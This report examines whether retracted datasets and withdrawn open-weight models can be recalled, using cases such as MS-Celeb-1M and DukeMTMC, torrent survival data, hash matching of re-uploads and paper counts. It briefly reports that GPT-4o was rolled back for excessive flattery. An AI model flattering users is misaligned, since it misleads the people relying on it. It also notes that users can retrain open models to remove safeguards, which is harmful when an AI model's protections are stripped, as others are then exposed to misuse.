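# Dataset retractions as evidence on whether released AI artifacts can be recalled

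## What it means to withdraw a dataset or a model

AI research depends on shared files. Universities, companies and volunteer groups publish AI artifacts (datasets, model weights and code files that people can copy and use without the maker's involvement) for anyone to download. Sometimes they take one down, for instance because it contains illegal material or because the people in its photographs never agreed to be there. By then strangers may have copies. Can anyone still take the artifact back?

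### Datasets, weights and how people publish them

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs with names attached. Developers use it to test a model or to train one, which means adjusting the model until its outputs fit the examples. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset as a snapshot of the real world for a particular learning task. Tiny Images holds 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square. The more than 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B are only links to material on the public web, not pictures, according to LAION (2023), the non-profit that made it.

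Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and training pipeline.

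Some dataset creators host their files on a laboratory's web page, while others use a repository. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) names Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository among the widely used repositories. Hugging Face also hosts model weights. Model developers have more choice about how much to release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from internal use, through hosted access, to full release of weights, data and code. Users of a hosted model send it requests while the provider keeps the weights. Some owners instead gate a model, which *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) describes as placing it behind an access boundary that the owner defines. A typical gate asks people to identify themselves or accept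 terms. If users can then download the model, they still end up with a copy, so for the purpose of recall, this kind of gated release belongs with open release.

### Withdrawal, retraction and recall

Withdrawal, the simplest of the three acts, means that the maker or host stops offering the artifact. Copies people already have remain in place.

Retraction is the withdrawal of a dataset in response to a fault or an ethical or legal objection, even if no one states that reason publicly. Creators often don't state it. Microsoft, for example, never said that it removed MS-Celeb-1M, a large face-recognition dataset, on ethical grounds. Its explanation was that "the research challenge is over". *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) still counts the removal as a retraction, because it came days after the second of two critical reports and because the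 end of a challenge is not by itself a common reason to delete a dataset. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader term "deprecation", which also covers withdrawals for routine reasons, such as a new version or the end of a grant.

A recall goes further than a withdrawal because it is meant to stop both new downloads and the use of copies already taken. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as a measure aimed at keeping it off the market, and recall as a measure aimed at getting the system back from those who deploy it, taking it out of service or disabling it. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model "withdraw or recall the model". Because the Act defines both measures by their aim, a provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense while copies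 kept running.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) see no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies of an open-weight model. They contrast OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people had downloaded. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise rules out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

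These statements concern complete recall, but partial recall may still be useful. A partial recall measure is any step that leaves some copies of a released artifact in place but makes it harder to find, get or use the artifact, or to publish work that relies on it. For example, a host might delete re-uploads, or a conference might refuse papers that rely on a retracted dataset.

### Two ways a retraction can work

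Peng and colleagues distinguish two ways a retraction might reduce harm. It can make the data unavailable, which puts a hard limit on use, or it can exert what they call a normative influence by signalling to researchers that they should no longer use the data.

Making data unavailable works to the extent that the person withdrawing it controls its distribution. Mirrors, which are copies offered from another address or by another party, weaken that control. So do torrents, which let downloaders share pieces of a file with each other without a central host. Derivatives also weaken it, because someone may have published a subset of the data, a relabelled version or a model trained on it under a different name and owner. Peng and colleagues borrow the phrase "runaway data" for material that has spread beyond control in these ways.

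A withdrawal can work as a signal even when copies are everywhere, provided people receive it and care about it. The clearest example is Tiny Images, whose creators published a letter asking researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. Papers with Code, an index of machine-learning research, then put a warning on the dataset's page that it "should not be used". Longjohn and colleagues reproduce that warning as a model of good practice. Most creators have been vaguer. Of the six cases that Luccioni and colleagues examined, three came with no explanation on the dataset's own site, and only the Tiny Images creators asked people to stop using the data. A student who finds a mirror of one of the other datasets may not know that anything is wrong, or whether the objection extends to a cropped or cleaned-up derivative.

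Journals have long retracted articles, mostly by marking them as retracted, since printed and downloaded copies remain in circulation. Publishers use watermarks and notices, and the Committee on Publication Ethics exists partly to deal with such cases. Peng and colleagues cite several studies that found authors still citing articles after their retraction, and suggest that one cause is that a paper's status is often unclear in some of the places where people find it. Dataset creators have not had even a standard procedure like this one.

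The two routes can also interfere with each other. When Microsoft took down the MS-Celeb-1M website, it removed the official copy of the licence, which forbade redistributing the dataset. Deletion can also obstruct critics. The scholars Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, quoted by Peng and colleagues, have argued that researchers need some access to vanished datasets to study the systems built on them. Keeping the page up, without the files but with the reason for their removal, avoids part of this problem.

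Withdrawal as a signal to stop using an artifact has limited effect when the artifact is dangerous. The signal influences people who want the approval of journals, employers or colleagues, but someone who wants to commit fraud has little reason to heed it.

### Availability, use and harm

Saying that a retraction "worked" can mean that copies are no longer available, that people use them less, or that less harm follows. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

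A file may sit on a torrent for years without anyone opening it. People may also keep using a dataset's derivatives after the original disappears, as Peng and colleagues found with DukeMTMC, a video dataset for tracking people across cameras. Harm can persist even when use falls. A hundred academics who compare algorithms on a face dataset may do less damage than one police force that builds a surveillance system from it, so a large fall in the number of users could leave most of the harm in place if the most harmful users remain. A model trained before the retraction keeps working even if its owner never touches the dataset again. Users may also switch to an equally objectionable substitute, which would leave the harm undiminished.

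Researchers can measure some of these outcomes much more confidently than others. Availability is the easiest to measure, although a working download link proves that a copy exists, while a failed search is only weak evidence that none does. Use can be traced when users publish. Peng and colleagues studied it by reading nearly 1,000 papers, but they treat their counts as lower bounds, and most of their analysis does not cover use outside published research. Use of open weights is harder to trace. Tse and colleagues note that developers cannot observe what happens to a model after release or trace a particular misuse to its source. Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure directly.

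### The main withdrawals since 2019

Luccioni and colleagues documented the best-known dataset cases up to 2022. LAION's own notice covers LAION-5B, and the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), covers the speech generator VibeVoice-TTS. Journalists covered the rest. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* and Android Authority reported on the language model WizardLM-2. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* described the removal of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

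| Artifact | Year | Stated reason | Who withdrew it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M (face images) | 2019 | None on its website; to the press, "the research challenge is over" | Microsoft | Peng and colleagues |
| DukeMTMC (video of pedestrians) | 2019 | None on its website; a lead author later apologised for breaching ethics-review rules | Its authors | Luccioni and colleagues |
| ImageNet, in part (over 600,000 images) | 2019 | "Potentially offensive" categories of people | Its creators | Luccioni and colleagues |
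| Tiny Images (small web images) | 2020 | Offensive content, in pictures too small to screen | Its authors | Luccioni and colleagues |
| MegaFace (face images) | By 2022 | Goals met; upkeep a burden | Its creators | Luccioni and colleagues |
| LAION-5B (links to images) | 2023 | Caution after a report of links to suspected child abuse imagery | LAION | LAION |
| WizardLM-2 (language model weights) | 2024 | Developers had missed a required test for toxic output | Microsoft | Android Authority |
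| Stable Diffusion, an older version (image model weights) | 2024 | "Planned deprecation" of unmaintained models and code | Runway | ABC News |
| VibeVoice-TTS (code) | 2025 | Uses "inconsistent with the stated intent" | Microsoft | Microsoft |

The reasons makers give for a withdrawal deserve some suspicion. MegaFace's creators seem to have announced that its goals were met shortly after a *New York Times* investigation suggested that the dataset might violate an Illinois privacy law. Runway described its removal as planned, but it came days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still public. Hosts also withdraw artifacts. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had removed a model that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks.

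The evidence also has a selection problem, because Luccioni and colleagues chose highly visible, controversial datasets, and well-known datasets get copied more. An obscure dataset that its author deleted after a dozen downloads might have disappeared without anyone writing a paper about it. The famous cases may therefore make withdrawal look less effective than it usually is, but they are the right comparison for an artifact that many people want.

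### From datasets to weights

Datasets provide the longest record of what happens after a withdrawal. The earliest dataset case in the table came five years before the first case involving model weights, so researchers have had time to look for copies and count the papers that used the data. Academic users also tend to name the data they worked with, even if imprecisely.

Copying works in much the same way whatever a file contains, so the lessons about availability should apply fairly directly to model weights. Lessons about use and harm need more care, because weights and datasets differ in size, cost to reproduce, ease of use and the kind of harm they can do.

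Datasets and models overlap in file size. At three bytes per pixel, Tiny Images comes to about 250 gigabytes uncompressed. A model with 1.5 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 3 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs 2 terabytes. Small models are therefore easier to share than many datasets, while the largest are hard to store and mirror. Unlike a set of weights, which is self-contained, a list of links such as LAION-5B loses value as the linked pages disappear.

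Weights are harder to reproduce than scraped datasets, which seems to make them easier to recall, at least in principle. Anyone with a web crawler and the original method can roughly recreate a scraped dataset. Rebuilding a model means repeating its training, usually without the original data or pipeline, so the existing copies are almost the only supply. But a rival may release an equally good model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, which suggests that substitutes for a withdrawn model arrive quickly.

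Most uses of a dataset require further work, typically training a model, whereas model weights are ready to run. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially disable any external filter and can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards. Some dataset derivatives are also ready to use. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which people could use "out-of-the-box" for face recognition. However, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

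The objections to the retracted datasets mostly concern the people in them, who lost privacy or appeared under insulting labels. Concerns about model weights are more often about what a user can make the model do. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The type of harm affects how much a partly successful retraction helps. If each user of a face dataset adds a little to the harm, halving the number of users reduces the harm roughly in proportion. If the danger is that one capable person will use a model to build a weapon, a retraction that stopped nine in ten users could leave the risk almost unchanged. The same would be true of a dataset that taught models how to build one.

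## A simple model of how copies outlast the original

### Where the copies go

A download puts a copy on someone's disk, where the maker of the dataset or model cannot see or delete it. Many people do nothing more with their copy, but others pass it on as a mirror, a torrent, a derivative dataset or a trained model.

Copies of MS-Celeb-1M spread by all of these routes. Microsoft closed the dataset's website in April 2019. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports that the files appeared in June on Academic Torrents, a site where researchers share data, shortly after Harvey's project had posted about their disappearance. By 10 June, people in at least nine countries were redistributing the files, and the torrent had 44 downloads. Most of the sharing came from Hyper.ai, a Chinese company that offers datasets to teachers and students. Imperial College London and the group InsightFace offered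 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the dataset to entrants in a competition that autumn. In November, Microsoft researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M, and their project put a smaller version of the dataset on GitHub.

Peng and colleagues later found the original on Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive, along with five derived datasets that contained its images. Twenty of the 21 repositories of trained models were also still available. Images from DukeMTMC survived only in two derived datasets.

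Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models two or more steps from the original. These chains are hard to trace because uploaders often don't say which model they started from. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a mapping project that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models.

### How torrents live and die

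*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) describes how the most common kind of torrent works. The shared file is divided into pieces, often of 256 kilobytes, and a small index file lists a hash for each piece. A hash is a short code computed from data. Identical data always gives the same code, and changing a single byte gives a different one. The downloader fetches pieces from other users, checks each against its hash, and then offers it to others.

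A torrent can be downloaded in full while at least one person with the complete file, called a seeder, is online. Once the last seeder leaves, the remaining users can finish only if they hold every piece between them. *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) reports that 38% of 46,227 torrents on the public index Mininova lost all their seeders within a month. In a closer study of 832 torrents, the remaining users could not rebuild the file in 86% of the torrents without seeders.

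Seeders came back in 64% of the torrents that had lost them, after an average gap of 43 hours, and the file then stayed available for about 13 hours. Kaune and colleagues think this probably happens because many torrent programs rejoin old torrents whenever they start up. A withdrawn dataset's torrent could therefore be dead when someone checks it and work again two days later.

Mininova served the general public, and most of its seeders left within four hours. Torrents of research data may last longer, since some people share them to preserve the data. Academic Torrents exists to protect data from "the rise and fall of dataset hosting providers". A single university that leaves a machine running can keep a dataset available after every casual sharer has left.

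### Finding a renamed copy

Renaming a file does not change its hash. In Cohen's specification, the file name is "purely advisory". Two torrent programs compare hashes to check that they have the same file, and they disconnect if the hashes differ. A hosting site can likewise look for re-uploads by computing the hash of each new file and comparing it with the hashes of withdrawn files.

In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison across Hugging Face to save storage. Of 5.69 million model files, 1.18 million were exact duplicates, and a third of repositories contained at least one. Many came from users re-uploading a popular model unchanged. A host could find copies of a withdrawn model the same way, but so can people who want the model. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual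 AI Models of Real People* describes a site that lets visitors look up disguised re-uploads by hash.

Matching files by exact hash fails once someone alters the file, and people often alter model files for ordinary reasons. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined 1,000 popular repositories of compressed language models. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model at the same compression setting, and in 724 of those the publishers had no file in common. A list of exact hashes would have to include every publisher's version.

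Looser matching can close part of this gap. Wang and Buyya found that even in the pairs of files that differed most, a median of 81% of the comparable bytes matched. *modelDNA* describes a fingerprint that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with seven billion weights, and it cites at least ten papers on signals that survive further training or merging with another model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that platforms could use fingerprints to recognise a malicious model after alteration, much as they already use perceptual hashes to match pictures that look alike. Either method works only where somebody scans the files, so neither can reach a copy on a private disk.

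### The chance that a copy comes back

Suppose that n people hold a copy when the maker withdraws an artifact, and that each of them will repost it with probability p, independently of the rest. One holder stays quiet with probability 1 − p, and all n stay quiet with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one copy reappears is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 500 holders and a 1% chance that each reposts, the chance that at least one does is 99.3%. If p is 0.1%, it drops to 39%. When p is small, the chance of a repost depends almost entirely on n times p, the expected number of reposters, so 50 holders at 1% also give about 39%. Keeping the chance below 5% with p at 1% requires no more than five holders. A maker who notices a mistake within minutes might meet that limit, but a popular release passes five downloads almost at once.

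The value of p depends on the period it covers. If each of 500 holders has a 0.1% chance of reposting per year, and all of them keep their copies, the chance of a reappearance within five years is 92%. The formula gives only the chance of a first repost. A host may delete that repost, but by then more people may have downloaded it, which would raise n for the next one. The formula also leaves out private use, since the original holders can go on using their copies even if nobody reposts one.

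The weakest part of the model is its assumption that holders decide independently. News of a removal reaches many of them at once and may prompt them to act. If publicity raised p from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of a reappearance among 500 holders would rise from 39% to 99.3%. 404 Media describes users organising to save models after their host announced a ban. The publicity may be brief. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied the forum Kiwi Farms after Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, dropped it in September 2022. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold and traffic to its main domains doubled, but only for a few days. Those figures measure interest in a website rather than reposting of files, but a few days would be long enough to upload a dataset.

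Shared causes can also make copies disappear together. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* warns that one human error can damage every replica under the same administrator, and *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* warns that even small correlations can make estimates of reliability "wildly optimistic". These correlations are a problem for preservation, but they help a recall. If all 500 holders kept their only copy in accounts on one hosting site, the host could delete every copy. Shared attitudes have a similar effect. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers turn against a dataset and nobody reposts it, and an even chance that p is 2%. The average p is still 1%, but the chance of a reappearance is about 50%, not 99.3%.

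Holders also differ in how likely they are to repost. In *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?*, Cuevas (2010) identified the publishers of more than 55,000 torrents and found that a small fraction of them supplied 66% of the content and 75% of the downloads. For a given average p, this unevenness makes a reappearance more likely. If one of 500 holders is a committed archivist with a 50% chance of reposting and the others have no chance, the average is 0.1% and the chance of a reappearance is 50%. If all 500 holders had a 0.1% chance, it would be 39%.

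Nobody knows the real number of holders (n) or the real chance that each one reposts (p) for any of the well-known withdrawals. Download counts are an unreliable measure of n. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that bots and repeated downloads inflate them, while one download can supply a large private deployment and other platforms go uncounted. Estimating p is even harder, because holders who decide not to repost leave no trace. The return of MS-Celeb-1M suggests that n times p was not tiny for that dataset. It can't show whether there were 500 holders at 1% or 50,000 at 0.01%, because the formula gives practically the same result for both.

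### Datasets made of links

LAION-5B and its successor, DataComp CommonPool, are exceptions to much of this because they link to pictures instead of including them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes CommonPool as a table of 12.8 billion web addresses with captions, and a script that downloads each picture from its original site. If the site has removed a picture, the script can't download it.

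*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that about 10% of LAION-5B links were dead within roughly a year of the dataset's release. Oh, Park and colleagues could still download 76.1% of the DataComp images they tried for *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026). CommonPool's makers had fetched every image before they published the table in 2023, so nearly a quarter of the links had failed in about three years. Some of those images may still be online, since more sites now block automated downloads. Decay on this scale is normal for the web. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. Cooper (2024) points out in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* that nobody can fully rebuild a LAION dataset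 from its links, because some images are missing.

Web archives preserve some of what the sites have lost. Hong and colleagues sampled 1,000 dead links and found records for 21.3% of them in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. More importantly, link decay doesn't affect pictures that people have already saved. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes a tool that could download all five billion images in a week using ten machines. By the time LAION withdrew the list in December 2023, anyone with that equipment had had more than a year to download the images.

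For a dataset of links to pictures, the relevant n is the number of people who saved the pictures, and download counts are a poor measure of it. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024, but those are downloads of the tables of links, not the pictures. Link decay makes the dataset worse for new users, but links fail whether or not their pictures prompted the complaint, and some of the pictures that did may be among the last to disappear.

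### Use can fall much further than harm

The figures below are invented to illustrate how harm can fall much less than use does. In this example, most users are casual, and most of them stop using the artifact. A small, determined group causes nearly all the harm, and most of that group continues to use it.

| Illustrative group | Share of users | Share of the group who stop | Share of harm before withdrawal | Contribution to fall in use | Contribution to fall in harm |
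|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90% | 80% | 5% | 72 points | 4 points |
| Determined | 10% | 5% | 95% | 0.5 points | 4.75 points |
| All users | 100% | 72.5% | 100% | 72.5% | 8.75% |

To find the fall in use, multiply each group's share of users by the fraction of that group who stop, then add the results. The fall in harm is calculated the same way from each group's share of harm, assuming that harm within a group falls in proportion to its number of users. Use falls by 72.5% and harm by 8.75%.

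The gap between the fall in use and the fall in harm comes from the assumption that determined users cause 95% of the harm. If they caused half of it, harm would fall by 42.5%. If every user caused the same amount, the determined tenth would cause a tenth of the harm, and harm would fall by 72.5%, the same as use.

The real shares are unknown, and studying only some of the users can be very misleading. In the invented example, a study that observed only casual users would report an 80% fall in use, even though more than 90% of the harm remained.

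## Counts of research papers that used withdrawn datasets

Peng and colleagues made the most thorough count of academic use after a dataset's withdrawal. They read 946 papers connected with three image datasets and recorded which data each paper used. The creators of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had retracted them in April 2019.

### How the count worked

Peng and colleagues started from a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces or people, each with at least 100 citations. MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were the most cited retracted datasets on the list. The team added Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 face dataset that its creators had not withdrawn, because its age let them study changes over a longer period.

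None of the datasets had a permanent identifier to search for, so the team used Semantic Scholar, a research index, to list the papers that cited the article introducing each dataset. They then searched the text of those papers for keywords and read the surrounding passages to find the names of derivatives. They added the papers that cited any derivative with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 they had 1,404 papers for MS-Celeb-1M, 1,393 for DukeMTMC and 7,732 for LFW.

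They sampled 20% of the papers on each list, or 400 if that was fewer, spread across the years of publication. The lead author coded the whole sample alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed.

Peng and colleagues had to read the papers because citations don't reliably show which dataset a paper used. The most popular derivative of DukeMTMC is DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images for re-identification (recognising the same person in footage from different cameras). Of the 142 sampled papers that used it, 63 cited only the article about the derivative, 29 cited only the article about the original, and 50 cited both. Some authors wrote "DukeMTMC" when they apparently meant the derivative. Peng's team spotted one such case because the numbers of images and people in the paper matched DukeMTMC-ReID exactly. In 42 of 446 cases, the team couldn't fully work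 out which data a paper had used.

### What researchers used in 2020

In the sampled papers from 2020, Peng and colleagues found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. They sampled about a fifth of each list, so the full lists probably contain around 270 and 365 uses, respectively. Sampling error alone could move those estimates by roughly 65 and 75 in either direction. A paper that tested a method on two derivatives would count as two uses.

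Only one of the 73 DukeMTMC uses involved the original dataset, and 63 involved DukeMTMC-ReID. For MS-Celeb-1M, 11 uses involved the original, 17 involved a derived dataset and 26 involved a model already trained on the images. The detailed counts in the same paper can be added up to find how much of each version's recorded use came from 2020.

| Version | Uses in the whole sample | Uses in 2020 papers | Share from 2020 |
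|---|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC, original | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| DukeMTMC, derived datasets | 171 | 72 | 42% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, original | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, derived datasets | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, trained models | 38 | 26 | 68% |

The original DukeMTMC, which the team could no longer find anywhere, had almost disappeared from new papers. The original MS-Celeb-1M, which was still on Academic Torrents, had declined less, if it had declined at all. One would expect this if removing a file reduced its use while researchers kept using whatever they could still download. But derivatives are always newer than their originals, so more of their use would have come from 2020 even without a retraction. Researchers may also have been moving to the derivatives anyway because they were cleaner or better suited to a particular task. And 14 uses is a very small sample for inferring a trend.

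Switching from the original dataset to a derivative changes little for the people pictured. DukeMTMC-ReID shows the same pedestrians, who still hadn't consented, and critics of re-identification research worry about the same kind of surveillance that drew attention to DukeMTMC.

The retractions caused some inconvenience. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people looking for the missing data. One was from a student who was stuck on a thesis because the papers on the subject all used DukeMTMC. Another person knew that DukeMTMC had been withdrawn after a privacy investigation and asked for another source or a substitute. A third had found MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents but complained that the images were already cropped or aligned. If that was right, at least one torrent that people took for the original was a derivative.

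Derivatives were easier to obtain than the original datasets. The two most popular derivatives of DukeMTMC were still available to download, as were several derived versions of MS-Celeb-1M and nearly all the models trained on it.

### Why a blog post gives a different number

In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan reported, while their research was still under way, that at least 135 papers had used DukeMTMC data after its removal. At least 116 of them used derived datasets. Some of the papers appeared at CVPR and AAAI, among the field's most prestigious conferences.

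The blog post's 135 is the number of papers the team had found so far, starting from June 2019, when the post says the dataset was removed. The later paper dates the removal to April, and its 73 is the number of uses during 2020 in a one-fifth sample. That sample implies about 365 uses that year, which is consistent with the blog post's "at least 135" papers. Adding the two figures would count many papers twice.

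The share of use that came through derivatives also differs, at 86% in the blog post and 99% in the paper. Imprecise naming may explain much of the gap. Some of the 19 papers that the team did not assign to a derivative in the blog post may have used DukeMTMC-ReID but called it DukeMTMC, and the team could have reclassified papers like these when they read the sample closely.

### Tiny Images and the datasets made from it

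Luccioni and colleagues studied six deprecated datasets. They circulated the first version of the study in October 2021 as *The Problem of Zombie Datasets*, with Frances Corry as lead author. A zombie dataset is one that people keep sharing and using after its creators have withdrawn it. In the published version, they report that DukeMTMC, MegaFace and Tiny Images remained in wide circulation and were still used in both industry and academia. They support this with examples rather than a count of papers.

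A count for Tiny Images would be especially useful, because only its creators asked people to stop using the data. If a clear request makes a large difference, use of Tiny Images should have fallen further than use of the other two. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two subsets of Tiny Images, are among the most familiar datasets in machine learning. Luccioni and colleagues note that both stayed active after Tiny Images was withdrawn, and present this as a failure to re-examine related datasets. How serious the failure is depends on the objection to Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 sorts its pictures into ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks, so it doesn't reproduce the slurs that critics found among the labels of Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 does include categories of people, who had no more say in being included than anyone else in Tiny Images. A count of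 CIFAR papers would therefore show that material from a withdrawn dataset remains popular, but not that the harm behind the withdrawal continues to the same degree.

CIFAR also has a technical fault. Up to 10% of its test images have duplicates among the training images, so a model can score well partly by memorizing them. Researchers replaced the duplicates and published a corrected version called ciFAIR, but according to Luccioni and colleagues, others kept using the original. One likely reason is that scores on ciFAIR aren't directly comparable with years of earlier CIFAR scores. Anyone who gives up a standard benchmark on ethical grounds also loses direct comparability with earlier results.

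### Withdrawn datasets in software projects

For *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), Chen, Yoshida and Takada searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software projects that used any of seven withdrawn datasets. They searched by dataset name between April and December 2022 and found eight projects using MegaFace, five using VGGface, four each using MS-Celeb-1M and Brainwash, and two each using Tiny Images and DukeMTMC. They found none using UCCS.

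In a survey of 263 popular image-analysis projects, 116 named the datasets they used, and six of those (about 5%) used one that had been withdrawn. Ten projects used CIFAR. The other 147 projects didn't name their data, so more than six may have used withdrawn datasets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that fewer systems now use withdrawn datasets, noting that they found only four projects based on MS-Celeb-1M, while Peng and colleagues had found 21. But the two teams searched in very different ways. Peng and colleagues followed links from papers to code and then searched GitHub for the names of six kinds of face-recognition model. Chen and colleagues searched Google for the dataset's name together with the word "GitHub". A repository called FaceNet or ArcFace could easily turn up in one search and not the other, so the drop from 21 to four is very weak evidence of a decline. A fair test would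 have rechecked the same 21 repositories.

### Did the withdrawals reduce use?

The counts leave little doubt that researchers kept using the data after it was withdrawn. Determining whether withdrawal reduced that use requires a comparison with similar datasets that stayed available.

A withdrawal can limit a dataset's use even if more papers use the dataset afterwards than before. Suppose that 100 papers a year used a dataset before its withdrawal and 120 did afterwards. If the use of a similar dataset grew from 100 papers a year to 240 over the same period, the withdrawal might have halved the use that would otherwise have taken place. Machine-learning research was growing quickly around 2020, so comparing counts from before and after a withdrawal could well understate its effect.

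Peng and colleagues plotted LFW alongside the two retracted datasets, but it is a poor control. It was nine years older, researchers mainly used it to test face verification, and its website gained a warning in autumn 2019. Other re-identification benchmarks would be a better comparison for DukeMTMC, but none of the counts here makes that comparison. One paper that Peng and colleagues quote tested its method on Market1501, CUHK03, DukeMTMC and MSMT17. If such papers began to drop DukeMTMC after April 2019 while keeping the others, that would be good evidence that the retraction had an effect.

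The 2020 figures could overstate how many people chose to use the data after it was withdrawn. Papers from 2020 came out at least eight months after the retractions, but research can take longer than that. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have begun before April 2019 and never heard about the retraction, while others may already have submitted their papers. The Reddit posts show that at least a few people did look for the data after the retractions.

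A count for 2022 or later would largely avoid the problem of delay, but nobody seems to have done one. Longjohn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that deprecated datasets often remain in use, including in peer-reviewed papers, but they relied on earlier work and gave no new figure.

The counts are also incomplete, because the lists omit papers that used unfamiliar derivatives or that Semantic Scholar had not yet indexed. When Peng and colleagues rebuilt the lists in August 2021, they found that the originals had missed 8% of the 2020 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 3% for DukeMTMC. These gaps strengthen the case that use continued, because the true totals must be higher. They help show whether use rose or fell only if they were larger in some years than in others.

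Finally, the counts mostly cover academic work. To get some idea of what companies do, Peng and colleagues read 14 online discussions about the commercial use of models trained on non-commercial data. One person wrote that "more or less everyone" assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues rightly call this evidence anecdotal.

Many academics who used retracted datasets probably didn't think they were ignoring a retraction. They cited DukeMTMC-ReID openly in papers for major conferences, and reviewers accepted it, so it seems more likely that the community had not received a clear message than that it had refused to comply. Less scrupulous users may also have ignored the retractions, given that even academics, who depend on the approval of their peers, kept using the datasets.

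### Notices do not travel with copies

Part of the problem is that a copy of a dataset made in 2017 doesn't include a warning its creators wrote in 2019. The warning has to reach each existing copy separately, and the creators usually don't know where the copies are.

Derived datasets and models often omitted restrictions that had been in the original licence from the start. The original licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research. Four of the seven derived datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a similar restriction, but only three of the 21 repositories of trained models did. Nine of the other repositories had a licence that allowed commercial use, and nine had no licence. Peng and colleagues' main table lists all 18 as having commercial licences, but the repositories without a licence did not expressly permit anything.

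DukeMTMC did better, since all four available derivatives that the team checked kept the non-commercial term. Its licence required people to pass on the same conditions with any derivative. The MS-Celeb-1M licence banned redistribution and set no terms for people who redistributed the data anyway. The comparison involves only a few derivatives, but it suggests that telling people to pass on the terms can work, at least among people who want to follow the rules.

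Deprecation notices spread more easily between dataset catalogues than between copies of a dataset. When Papers with Code marked MS-Celeb-1M as deprecated, the status also spread to other listings, including Google Dataset Search, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Researchers who search there may see the warning, but those who follow a link from an old paper to a derivative, or get a copy from a colleague, probably won't.

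Journal articles provide a much larger test, because publishers issue formal retraction notices and public databases collect them. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models, for 38,422 articles that journals had retracted before December 2022. Gracia estimated that the collection contained about 12,229 of them, or roughly one in three. In a sample of 145 confirmed matches, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction in the collection. Given the sample size, the true share is probably between 72% and 85%.

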